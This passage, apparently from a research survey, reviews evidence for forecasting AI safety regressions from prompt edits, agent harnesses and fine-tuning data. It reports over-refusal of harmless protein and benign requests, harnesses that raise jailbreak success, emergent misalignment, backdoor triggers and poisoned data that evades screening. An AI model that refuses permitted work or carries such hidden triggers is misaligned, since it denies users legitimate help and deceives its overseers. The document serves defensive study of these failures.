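In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly. They sent 36 questions about protein design to five models under four system-prompt conditions, five times each, for 3,600 trials in all. Twelve questions were about ordinary human proteins, and the other 24 about proteins from dangerous microbes or toxins. The first row of the table comes from their main study, which used a neutral prompt. The word counts are for the whole system prompt.

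| System prompt | Words | Amazon Nova Pro | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral research assistant | 16 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| None | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 80.6% |
| Asks for professional judgement about risks | 38 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Vouches for the user as a researcher | 31 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 87.2% |
| Says to refuse when in doubt | 32 | 86.7% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 80.6% |

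Length is a weak guide to what a prompt will do. The last two prompts differ in length by one word, but Nova Pro refused nothing under one and 86.7 percent under the other. The longest prompt had no effect on Nova Pro or Mistral. This comparison may understate how useful length is, because the researchers chose prompts with very different meanings. Nobody seems to have measured how well length predicts safety across ordinary edits.

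A high refusal rate is not the same as safety, because a model may also be refusing ordinary requests. Under the safety instruction, Nova Pro refused 156 of 180 trials. Only 120 of the 180 involved the riskier proteins, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 trials about ordinary human proteins, compared with at most one under the neutral prompt. A predictor trained on refusals alone would rate this instruction a complete success despite those extra refusals.

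The instruction did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate. The model refused every question about the riskier proteins under all the prompts, mostly because a filter in Anthropic's service blocked the request. Deleting a safety instruction could therefore cause a serious regression on Nova Pro but have no noticeable effect on Sonnet. The predictor needs information about the filters around the model as well as the content of the prompt.

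The prompt that vouched for the user may even have backfired, since Sonnet refused 61.7 percent of the harmless trials with it, up from 41.7 percent. But the increase could easily be chance, because each rate is based on only 12 questions and the confidence intervals overlap (30 to 54 percent and 49 to 73 percent), although Weidener and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping.

The choice of grader also affected the results. At first, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse less often with the safety instruction (77.2 percent) than with no system prompt (93.3 percent), because an automated grader often labelled long, substantive answers as non-responses. Without that label, the rates were 31.1 percent with the safety instruction and 15.0 percent with no system prompt. A different panel of graders scored the neutral prompt's results, so comparisons among the other four rows are more reliable.

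A team can use matched requests to check whether a safety edit reduces unsafe actions without stopping the model from doing permitted tasks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) pairs some of its adversarial scenarios with a "safe twin", a nearly identical task that company policy permits. Claude Opus 4.6 did something unsafe in 4 percent of the adversarial runs and completed 74 percent of the twins. Llama-3.3-70B did something unsafe in 7 percent of the adversarial runs but completed 98 percent of the twins. If an edit lowers the completion rate on twins as much as it lowers the unsafe rate, the model has probably become more reluctant in general.

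The effect of an instruction may be easier to predict when it names a specific behaviour. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tested prompts that asked for crash-safe code, which keeps its data intact if the program stops partway. An explicit request lowered the share of unsafe code by 14 percentage points for locally run models and by 21 points for models reached through an API. In a repeat on six tasks, the explicit request helped every model tested, with each of three wordings. Hinting that the code was for production use lowered the share by 9 points for the API models and made no difference for the local ones. These results are about code quality, so they may not apply to harmful requests.

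The effect of wording also depends on what the user asks for. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and reworded each one 25 times. The models still refused about 95 percent of the rewordings. The style of rewording made only a small difference, but the type of content mattered a lot. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse between zero and 24 percent of rewordings, depending on the type. Both models are old now, and Heverin changed the users' requests, not the system prompt. Still, it seems sensible for a predictor to estimate risk separately for each type of harm.

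### One model in several harnesses

The best evidence on tool configuration comes from Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, who put four GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific work, leaving the models themselves unchanged. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to every combination and to each model alone, and had three automated graders judge the replies. The effect of a harness is the difference

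ΔASR = ASR(with harness) − ASR(model alone),

where ASR is the attack success rate. In one test, an automated tester kept revising its request in response to the model's replies. These are the attack success rates:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
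| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

CACTUS and ChemToolAgent each raised GPT-5.5's rate from 2 to 60 percent, but CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 56 to 36 percent. GPT-5.5 looked far safer than GPT-5.2 when tested alone but was more dangerous inside CACTUS.

The rise in harmful results for GPT-5.5 is much more certain than the fall for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 went from 1 harmful result in 50 to 30, and by McNemar's test a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. GPT-5.2 went from 28 to 18, but the p-value for that drop could be anything from 0.002 to about 0.18, because the published totals don't show how many requests flipped each way. Lee and colleagues also ran this test only once per combination because of the cost. CACTUS may not make GPT-5.2 safer, but it clearly affects the two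 models differently.

Results for plain requests, sent without adversarial rewording, support the same conclusion. Each model had three attempts at every request, and a request counted toward the model's rate if any reply was harmful. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2 to 72 percent and GPT-5.5's from 4 to 50 percent, but left GPT-6-Luna's at 4 percent.

GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46 percent of plain requests when tested alone, but only 9 percent inside DrugAgent. It did not give more harmful answers there, perhaps because it got the chemistry wrong or never finished the task. A more capable model in the same harness might give more harmful answers. A team should therefore record refusals as well as harmful replies, since a fall in refusals can be an early warning.

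Capability scores would not have predicted these changes in attack success rate. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent raised accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 62 to 68 percent, and the attack success rate on plain requests from 2 to 20 percent. STELLA raised accuracy to 76 percent and left the attack success rate at 2 percent. DrugAgent cut accuracy to 28 percent and had by far the highest attack success rate.

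### Which part of the harness matters

Most of the rise in attack success rate over the model alone remained when Biomni's tools were switched off, so the evidence doesn't suggest that the tools are the main cause. In the multi-turn test, switching them off moved the rate from 56 to 60 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 28 to 22 percent for GPT-6-Luna. These are differences of two and three requests in single runs, so they could be noise. The instructions, the extra context or the repeated calls to the model may be responsible for the rise. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which, partly because removing a tool also disrupts the steps that depend on it.

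Counting tools would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the whole harness, but what the tools allow the agent to do could still matter. Asif and colleagues tested 13 models in simulated workplaces, in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. They compared a version in which the agent's actions had lasting effects with one that carried over only the text of the conversation. Lasting effects raised the rate of unsafe outcomes for every model, from 1% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 44% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the effect of write permission, though it compares two test environments rather than an agent before and after it was given write access.

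Combinations of tools seem to be especially risky. Attacks that chained several tool calls had the highest success rate for all 13 models. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for attacks that exploited approvals or other stored state. The danger of a new tool may therefore depend on what the agent can already access. If an agent can read three sensitive databases, giving it a tool that sends email creates three new ways for data to leak. Scenarios that spanned several workplace systems also had higher unsafe rates than those within one system, but the mix of attacks differed, so the number of systems may not be the cause.

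For systems with several agents, another candidate feature is how responsibility is divided. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent, partly because each agent checks less. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. A change that adds an agent or rewrites the roles could therefore have a yes-or-no feature for whether an agent is named as safety lead.

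None of these experiments directly tested the most common small edits, such as rewording a single tool description or adding one tool or permission to an otherwise unchanged agent.

### Pairing the change with the model

A predictor that knows only the change would have to give it the same risk on every model. The average effect of CACTUS in the multi-turn test was a rise of 29 points. That is half the real rise for GPT-5.5 and in the wrong direction for GPT-5.2. Adding a general risk level for each model doesn't solve the problem, because the change would still push every model the same way. The predictor needs a term for the pairing:

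ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βc + γm + δcm.

Here p is the probability of an unsafe result, α is a constant, βc is the usual effect of change c, γm is the general level of model m, and δcm is the extra effect of change c on model m. "Math expert", the safety instruction for Nova Pro and the chemistry harnesses would all need a large δ.

A new model has no history from which to estimate δ. To partly make up for this, the team can run a few requests on the exact combination before and after the change and use the result as a feature. If a change raises the rate of harmful replies to 60 percent, five independent requests have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one. If it raises the rate to only 8 percent, the chance is 34 percent. A short probe would therefore catch the worst combinations but miss many of the milder ones. For code, Morita and colleagues found that adding measured behaviour to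 the standard features improved predictions modestly, but nobody seems to have tried this for forecasting safety regressions.

### Candidate features

The table maps the five families of commit features to prompts and tools, and adds two rows based on the evidence. "Tested" means that researchers varied the feature, or something very close to it, and measured refusals or unsafe behaviour. "Indirect" means that the support comes from a related comparison. No one has checked whether any feature in the table predicts regressions in a record of real changes, which is the most important test.

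| Family | For a prompt | Evidence | For tools and permissions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Number of sections edited | Untested | Number of separate systems the agent can reach | Indirect |
| Size | Words added and removed | Tested, weak guide | Number of tools added or removed | Indirect, weak guide |
| Purpose | Stated reason for the edit | Untested, often missing | Stated reason for the new access | Untested |
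| History | Earlier edits to the same lines, and regressions that followed | Untested | Earlier incidents involving the same tool | Untested |
| Experience | Editor's earlier prompt changes on this model | Untested | Editor's earlier changes to this harness | Untested |
| Content (added) | Safety instruction added, removed or weakened | Tested | New power to make lasting changes | Indirect |
| Pairing (added) | This instruction on this model | Tested | This harness with this model | Tested |

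History and experience are the riskiest to borrow, because their effects already varied between software projects. An editor's experience may also matter less after the supplier replaces the model. Size is easy to record and worth keeping as a baseline, but the leaked prompts suggest that a raw count of edited words will mostly reflect operational text. The rough classifier of Patsakis and colleagues assigned about 58 percent of the words in system prompts to tools and procedures, and about 5 percent to safety.

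### Encoding one change

A hypothetical customer-service agent looks up orders and has a 1,200-word system prompt. To speed up its work, the team deletes a 12-word instruction, "Ask the user for confirmation before you change or delete any record." In the same release, the team gives the agent permission to write to the orders database.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Words removed / added | 12 / 0 |
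| Share of the prompt edited | 1% |
| Prompt sections edited | 1 |
| Stated purpose | New feature |
| Earlier edits to the deleted line | 2 |
| Editor's earlier changes to this agent | 14 |
| Safety instruction removed | 1 (yes) |
| Tools added | 0 |
| Systems the agent can write to, before / after | 0 / 1 |
| Deleted instruction covered the new permission | 1 (yes) |
| Model | Exact version |
| Unsafe rate before the change | 2% |
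| Similar changes already tested on this model | 0 |

The permission recorded should be the one the harness really grants. A ranking by words added would put this change at the very bottom.

The line "deleted instruction covered the new permission" is included because deleting the confirmation instruction and granting write access are more dangerous together. While the agent could only read records, it had nothing to confirm, so deleting the instruction alone would probably have changed nothing. Suppose a fitted model gives the deletion a weight of 0, write access a weight of 0.5, and the combination a further 1.5. An unsafe rate of 2 percent corresponds to log-odds of −3.89. Write access alone raises the log-odds to −3.39, or about 3 percent, and both edits together raise them to −1.89, or about 13 percent. If the agent's language model asks for confirmation without being told to, the combination's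 weight might be close to zero, and the same release would raise the rate only to about 3 percent.

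## Scoring fine-tuning data before training

A team has all of its fine-tuning data before training begins. If some examples weaken refusals more than others, the team could score each example to spot a likely regression before paying for the training run.

Screening training data for harmful text isn't enough, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then sent it 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of replies with the worst harm rating from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama-2-7B-Chat also got worse on both datasets. Later studies found the same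 effect in newer open models.

### Tracing the damage to particular examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the examples that make a fine-tuned model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples at a time and tested each resulting model with 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate was zero before fine-tuning, averaged 13 percent after training on 100 random examples, and reached 71 percent after training on 100 selected ones. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 66 percent.

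The 71 percent came from choosing examples that produced internal states in the model similar to those produced by harmful answers. A second method, based on gradients, reached 66.5 percent on Alpaca but did better than the first on Dolly, with 53 percent against 32.

A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per weight in the model, that gives the change in the error on an example when each weight moves slightly. Training on an example z moves the weights a small step against its gradient g(z). With step size η, the error on another example z′ then falls by about

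η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If z′ is a harmful answer, a large positive value means that training on z makes the model more likely to give that answer.

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers (g_harm) and of the safe answers (g_safe), and scored each training example by

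score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

They scaled the gradients to the same magnitude because using the raw values biased the scoring towards short answers. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer because a model usually starts to refuse or help within those tokens.

Real gradients have billions of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0, 1), and take three invented examples:

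| Example | g(z) | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to safe answers | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

B is the most similar to the harmful answers, but it is almost as similar to the safe ones, so training on it would push the model towards both. A gets the highest score because it would push the model only towards the harmful answers.

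Without the subtraction, the ranking was backwards. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to harmful answers alone, fine-tuning on the top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 5 percent, while fine-tuning on the bottom 100 gave 48 percent. With the subtraction, the rates were 53 and 17.5 percent.

Many of the selected examples had a recognisable format. In one selection from Alpaca, 45 of the top 100 were requests for lists, and another selection contained many maths questions. He et al. then rewrote the answers in random examples as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13 to 55.5 percent. This is good evidence that the format itself makes the model less safe, at least for this model. They suggest that such data may teach the model to open with "1." instead of an apology.

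### Scoring a million examples

Storing a full gradient for every example in a large dataset is impractical. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, introduced a cheaper method in October 2026 called SimpleLoRIF. It has six steps:

1. Run a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, on each training example, and calculate gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. The calculation works backwards from the output, so it can stop there.
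2. Compress each layer's gradient with a fixed random projection into a 32 × 32 grid, or 1,024 numbers. Random projection roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. Approximate the grid with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, whose products uᵢvⱼ fill it. This leaves 64 numbers per layer.
4. Compare two examples by calculating (u · u′)(v · v′) for each layer and adding up the results.
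5. Process a set of unsafe answers in the same way (Reddy and colleagues used 43,469), group them into clusters, and score each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
6. Remove the 20 percent of examples with the highest scores and train on the rest.

The shortcut in step 4 gives the same result as rebuilding the grids. For example, with u = (1, 2), v = (3, 1), u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), the shortcut gives 2 × 4 = 8. The rebuilt grids have rows (3, 1), (6, 2) and (2, 2), (0, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 8.

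Scoring all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took 61 minutes on eight H100 chips. Reddy and colleagues then trained four models on the filtered data and on several alternatives. They attacked each model by adding a string of characters, optimised for that request, to every harmful request. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
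|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SimpleLoRIF came first on all four, with little loss of capability. The advertised reduction of "up to 22%" is Qwen's relative drop, from 47.7 to 37.0 percent. Filtering lowered the rates by only 3 to 7 points against a second attack, which was spread over several conversation turns.

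Scores from a Qwen model also helped the Llama and Olmo models, so the ranking transfers for this purpose. It is less clear how much data to remove, since removing 40 percent on Llama 3.2 1B gave an attack success rate of 39 percent, slightly worse than removing nothing. Reddy and colleagues also compared the runs only with each other. Without each model's attack success rate before fine-tuning, we can't tell from these results whether any run was a safety regression.

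### When narrow data causes broad harm

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that weren't about programming. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. A scanner that checks only the code would therefore rate the harmful dataset and the harmless teaching dataset about the same.

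Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could reveal the connection. They took a Qwen and a Mistral model that had already gone through the insecure-code training, and collected harmful answers from each to questions unrelated to code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by similarity to those answers. The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing:

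| Model that supplied the gradients | Own harmful answers, before insecure-code training | Own harmful answers, after it | Other model's harmful answers, after it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The impressive 0.865 result required a model that was already misaligned and a sample of its harmful answers. A team has neither before training, so the result isn't a forecast. With the models as they were before the insecure-code training, the scores were close to chance for Qwen and slightly below it for Mistral. The method looks more useful for finding the cause of a regression after it happens, where it could help with the labelling problem for fine-tunes.

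Transfer between models was also unreliable. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with Mistral's own. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the result was 0.247, so secure code usually scored as more dangerous than insecure code. Reddy and colleagues think the link between insecure code and general harm is more indirect than the one they used to filter Tulu 3, and so depends more on the model.

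### Using activations and parameter drift

Gradients require a backward calculation through the model. A cheaper option is to use *activations*, the internal values a model computes while it processes text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start with 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtracting the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers gives a "compliance direction". The method picks the layer where the two kinds of answer separate best. Each training example then gets the score

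(h_answer − h_prompt) · v,

where h_answer is the average activation over the example's answer, h_prompt is the activation at the last token of its prompt, and v is the compliance direction. The prompt's activation stands in for the answer the model would have given without fine-tuning, because generating that answer for every example would be expensive.

When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 64 percent, compared with 37 percent for random examples and 1.5 percent for the lowest-scoring ones. They also report correlations above 0.9 between the score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers in seven datasets were, but these correlations don't measure how safe a model is after training on the data.

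In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a closely related tool. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and they can flag training data likely to strengthen a trait. They are an obvious candidate for predicting failures like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which a score based only on harmful requests could easily miss.

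A third approach measures *parameter drift*, the movement of the model's weights during training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model towards safe behaviour and another towards harmful behaviour. The resulting weight changes define a safety direction and a danger direction. Their score, SQSD, is how far a training step on one example would move the weights towards danger, minus how far it would move them towards safety. The formula resembles He and colleagues' score, but the reference directions come from complete training runs instead of the gradients of ten requests. The method needs a partly fine-tuned copy of the model, taken at a stage when safety is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

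Wang and colleagues tested the whole ranking, not only its extremes. They divided 5,000 examples into five equal groups from riskiest to safest and trained a separate model on each. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on Dolly:

| Score used for ranking | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
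| Reward model that rates the text | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

SQSD ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, while a random ranking would be correct once in 120 tries. He and colleagues' gradient score and the reward model each ranked them correctly in one of six settings. But the reward model, which only rates how safe the text of each example is, separated the riskiest group from the safest nearly as well as SQSD did, with an average gap of 44 points against 50. Scoring the text is therefore more promising than the research on gradients tends to suggest, and a team should try it before using a more elaborate method.

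| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful and a safe answer | One gradient per example | Top 100 Alpaca examples gave 66.5%, random ones 13% |
| SimpleLoRIF | A set of unsafe answers and a small model | Partial gradients, about 8 chip-hours for 939,343 examples | Removing the top 20% lowered the rate by 5 to 11 points |
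| DataShield | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | One forward pass per example | Removing the top 20% of Alpaca lowered the rate by 40 to 57 percent, in relative terms |
| SQSD | Two reference training runs and a partly fine-tuned model | Those runs, plus one gradient per example | Right order in 10 of 12 settings |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, datasets and attacks all differed. None of the three 2026 papers tests its method against either of the other two. All three use the score from He and colleagues as a baseline, and it did far better than random selection in some of the papers' tests and worse than random in others.

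The methods also flag different kinds of data as risky. Zhang and colleagues found that risky data tends to consist of open-ended questions with longer answers. The examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than the rest in 6 of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3, and more often included failed attempts to run code or simple arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. A simple feature such as the share of answers formatted as lists is easy to record, but it may not indicate risk in another dataset or model.

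### Forecasting a whole training run

All these methods rank examples within a dataset, but a release decision depends on whether the fine-tune as a whole will cause a safety regression. A ranking alone can't show that, because even a harmless dataset has a riskiest 20 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 Alpaca examples, with and without the fifth that DataShield scored as most dangerous. These are the attack success rates on one of their test sets:

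| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on all the data | After training on the filtered data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

The filter found harmful examples, since removing them lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests on every model. But two of the three filtered models still complied about three times as often as before fine-tuning. A team that assumed the models were safe because the filter worked would have released two serious regressions.

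The same data also added 11 points to one model's rate and more than 50 to the others'. As with prompts and tools, a forecast has to consider the change and the model together, along with the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates (the size of each training step) and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety with the same data.

The effects of fine-tuning examples do not add up linearly. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca dataset before training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Adding 250 of them lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 gave about the same rate, 22.1 percent. Summing the scores of all the examples in a dataset would not account for this leveling off.

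A short trial run could also mislead. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early in training, its weights moved quickly in the danger direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1. A team that extrapolated from early safety tests would have expected far less damage. The position of the weights might have given an earlier warning than the model's behaviour, though Wang and colleagues did not test it as a warning signal.

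A proper test of run-level forecasting would collect many fine-tunes with different data, models and settings, score each one before training, and measure its unsafe rate before and after. Each run would supply a single label, so a dataset with a million scored examples would still count as one case. Wang and colleagues' five-group experiments partly meet this standard, because every group was a separate training run. But within each setting, the runs shared a model, a source dataset, a size and a recipe. Across settings, the riskiest group's rate of harmful replies ranged from 30 to 80 percent, so rank alone is a poor predictor of how bad the outcome will be.

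Audits of public fine-tunes cover more varied training runs. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had built from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B and published online. On a 100-point safety scale, the Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the instruction-tuned model from the same family, and the Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher. The Llama average includes the raw base model, which had no refusal training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

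Of the 11 actual fine-tunes that remain, eight lost some safety and three lost more than 5 points. These figures don't show how often fine-tuning reduces safety in general, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

The stated purpose of a fine-tune was a poor guide to its effect. A model fine-tuned to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points, while Sushi-Coder, a coding model, lost 13.5. One Llama fine-tune for function calling lost 5.7 points. A Qwen fine-tune for the same purpose gained 18.5, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 30 points.

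Han and Takahashi also checked whether a model's internal "refusal direction" (the activation pattern associated with refusing) had moved during fine-tuning. Across 20 models, the amount of movement was only weakly related to the overall decline, an average across safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction had hardly moved. Measuring this movement requires the finished model, so it would come too late for a forecast anyway.

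Until someone tests it properly, a data score is best treated as one of several features of a fine-tune. The team could record the share of examples that score above a fixed cut-off, chosen using datasets it has already trained on and tested. A cut-off set at the top 20 percent of each dataset wouldn't work, because the share would always be 20 percent. The team could also record the model's exact version, its unsafe rate before training, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of refusal examples in the mix.

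### Data that passes the screen

The tests so far used data that nobody had designed to cause harm. An attacker can try to write data that the screening won't catch. Qi and colleagues built a tiny dataset that none of the content filters they tried flagged, and fine-tuning on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate to as much as 87 percent. Gradient scores are supposed to improve on content filters, but in October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety when the data comes from a source the team doesn't trust.

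Testing the finished model can still miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues also trained a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. The model gave harmful replies to 4 percent of ordinary test requests and 63 percent of those containing the trigger. A before-and-after comparison on ordinary requests would have shown a rise of only about 2 percentage points.

Clarke and colleagues reported in November 2026 that poisoned data with little effect on its own can matter once clean data is added (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*). A score that rates each example separately cannot capture this interaction. A team that adds clean data to a mixture that has already passed its checks should therefore test the whole mixture again.

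## Testing the predictor without leaking the answer

A team has to test its predictor on past changes because only those have known outcomes, but those outcomes can easily end up in the training data or the features. This *leakage* gives the predictor information that nobody would have had on the day of the prediction, so it scores better in the test than it will in use.

### Two errors in random cross-validation

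Much of the research on code uses ten-fold cross-validation and splits the changes at random. In *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (2015), Ming Tan and colleagues pointed out two errors in this method. Their example has ten changes, C1 to C10, in date order. C4 fixes a bug from C3, and C7 fixes a bug from C5. The task is to predict whether C6 is harmful on the day a developer submits it.

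To predict C6, cross-validation would train on C7 to C10, which don't exist yet on the day of C6. Sorting the changes by date and training only on C1 to C5 fixes that error, but the labels can still contain later information. The dataset marks C5 as "harmful" because C7 repaired it, whereas C5 would have looked clean on the day of C6.

Tan and colleagues tested the same kind of predictor both ways on a Cisco product and six open-source projects. In the time-ordered test, each model used only what people knew on the prediction date.

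| Project | Precision, cross-validation | Precision, time order | Recall, cross-validation | Recall, time order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco product | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
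| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Precision was 55.5 to 72.0 percent under cross-validation, but 18.5 to 59.9 percent when the predictor was trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, an average drop of 18.4 points. Recall fell even more. On Linux, the predictor caught half of the harmful changes under cross-validation and one in 25 when tested in time order.

Leakage may not explain the whole loss, because the cross-validated models also had roughly six to ten times as much training data in the six open-source projects. For Linux, each cross-validated model was trained on about 9,400 changes, compared with 1,608 on average for the time-ordered models. Tan and colleagues did not separate the effect of having more training data from the effect of leakage.

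Random splitting can also change which method appears to win. Hesamolhokama and colleagues compared three kinds of test on 11 Apache projects in their 2026 study. One was a random split, one trained a model on older commits and left it fixed, and one fed commits to the model in order and refitted it regularly. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and clean commits:

| Model | Random split | Time order, fixed model | Time order, refitted model |
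|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 0.720 | 0.583 | 0.636 |
| Lines added only | 0.667 | 0.596 | 0.637 |
| Logistic regression | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.579 |

With a random split, boosted trees looked clearly better than a count of added lines, but that advantage disappeared when the data was split in time order. A team that relied on the random split would have chosen the more complicated model without predicting any better.

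### Leaving a gap

Splitting the data by time causes another problem, because some recent harmful changes have not yet been labeled harmful. In the example with ten changes, two of the first five are harmful, but only one has that label on the day of C6. The model's training set would therefore have half the true base rate.

Tan and colleagues therefore left a gap between the training period and the test period. The training data stop before the prediction date, but their labels include everything people discovered up to that date. A gap of 0.2 years raised precision on Jackrabbit by 14.4 points on average, and a gap of one year raised it on PostgreSQL by 15.5 points. However, a longer gap makes the training data older. The time-ordered results in the first table already include a gap, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.4 years in the open-source projects.

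The test data also need time to mature, or the team will count changes with undiscovered failures as clean. Tan and colleagues left out the last 1.5 to 6.2 years of each open-source history for this reason. Test labels should therefore reflect everything known today, even though training labels should reflect only what people knew on the prediction date.

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage using two times for each label. The query time is when someone asks for the prediction, and the availability time is when the facts behind the label are complete. A test is free of leakage if every input predates the query time and every past label it uses was available by the query time.

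An audit of a benchmark with four datasets, on tasks such as forecasting which music genres a person will listen to, found that all four broke the rule. On three of them, the test supplied past answers several days before they would have been available. Withholding those answers until they were available lowered the scores of methods that used them by 3 to 17 percent and changed how the methods ranked.

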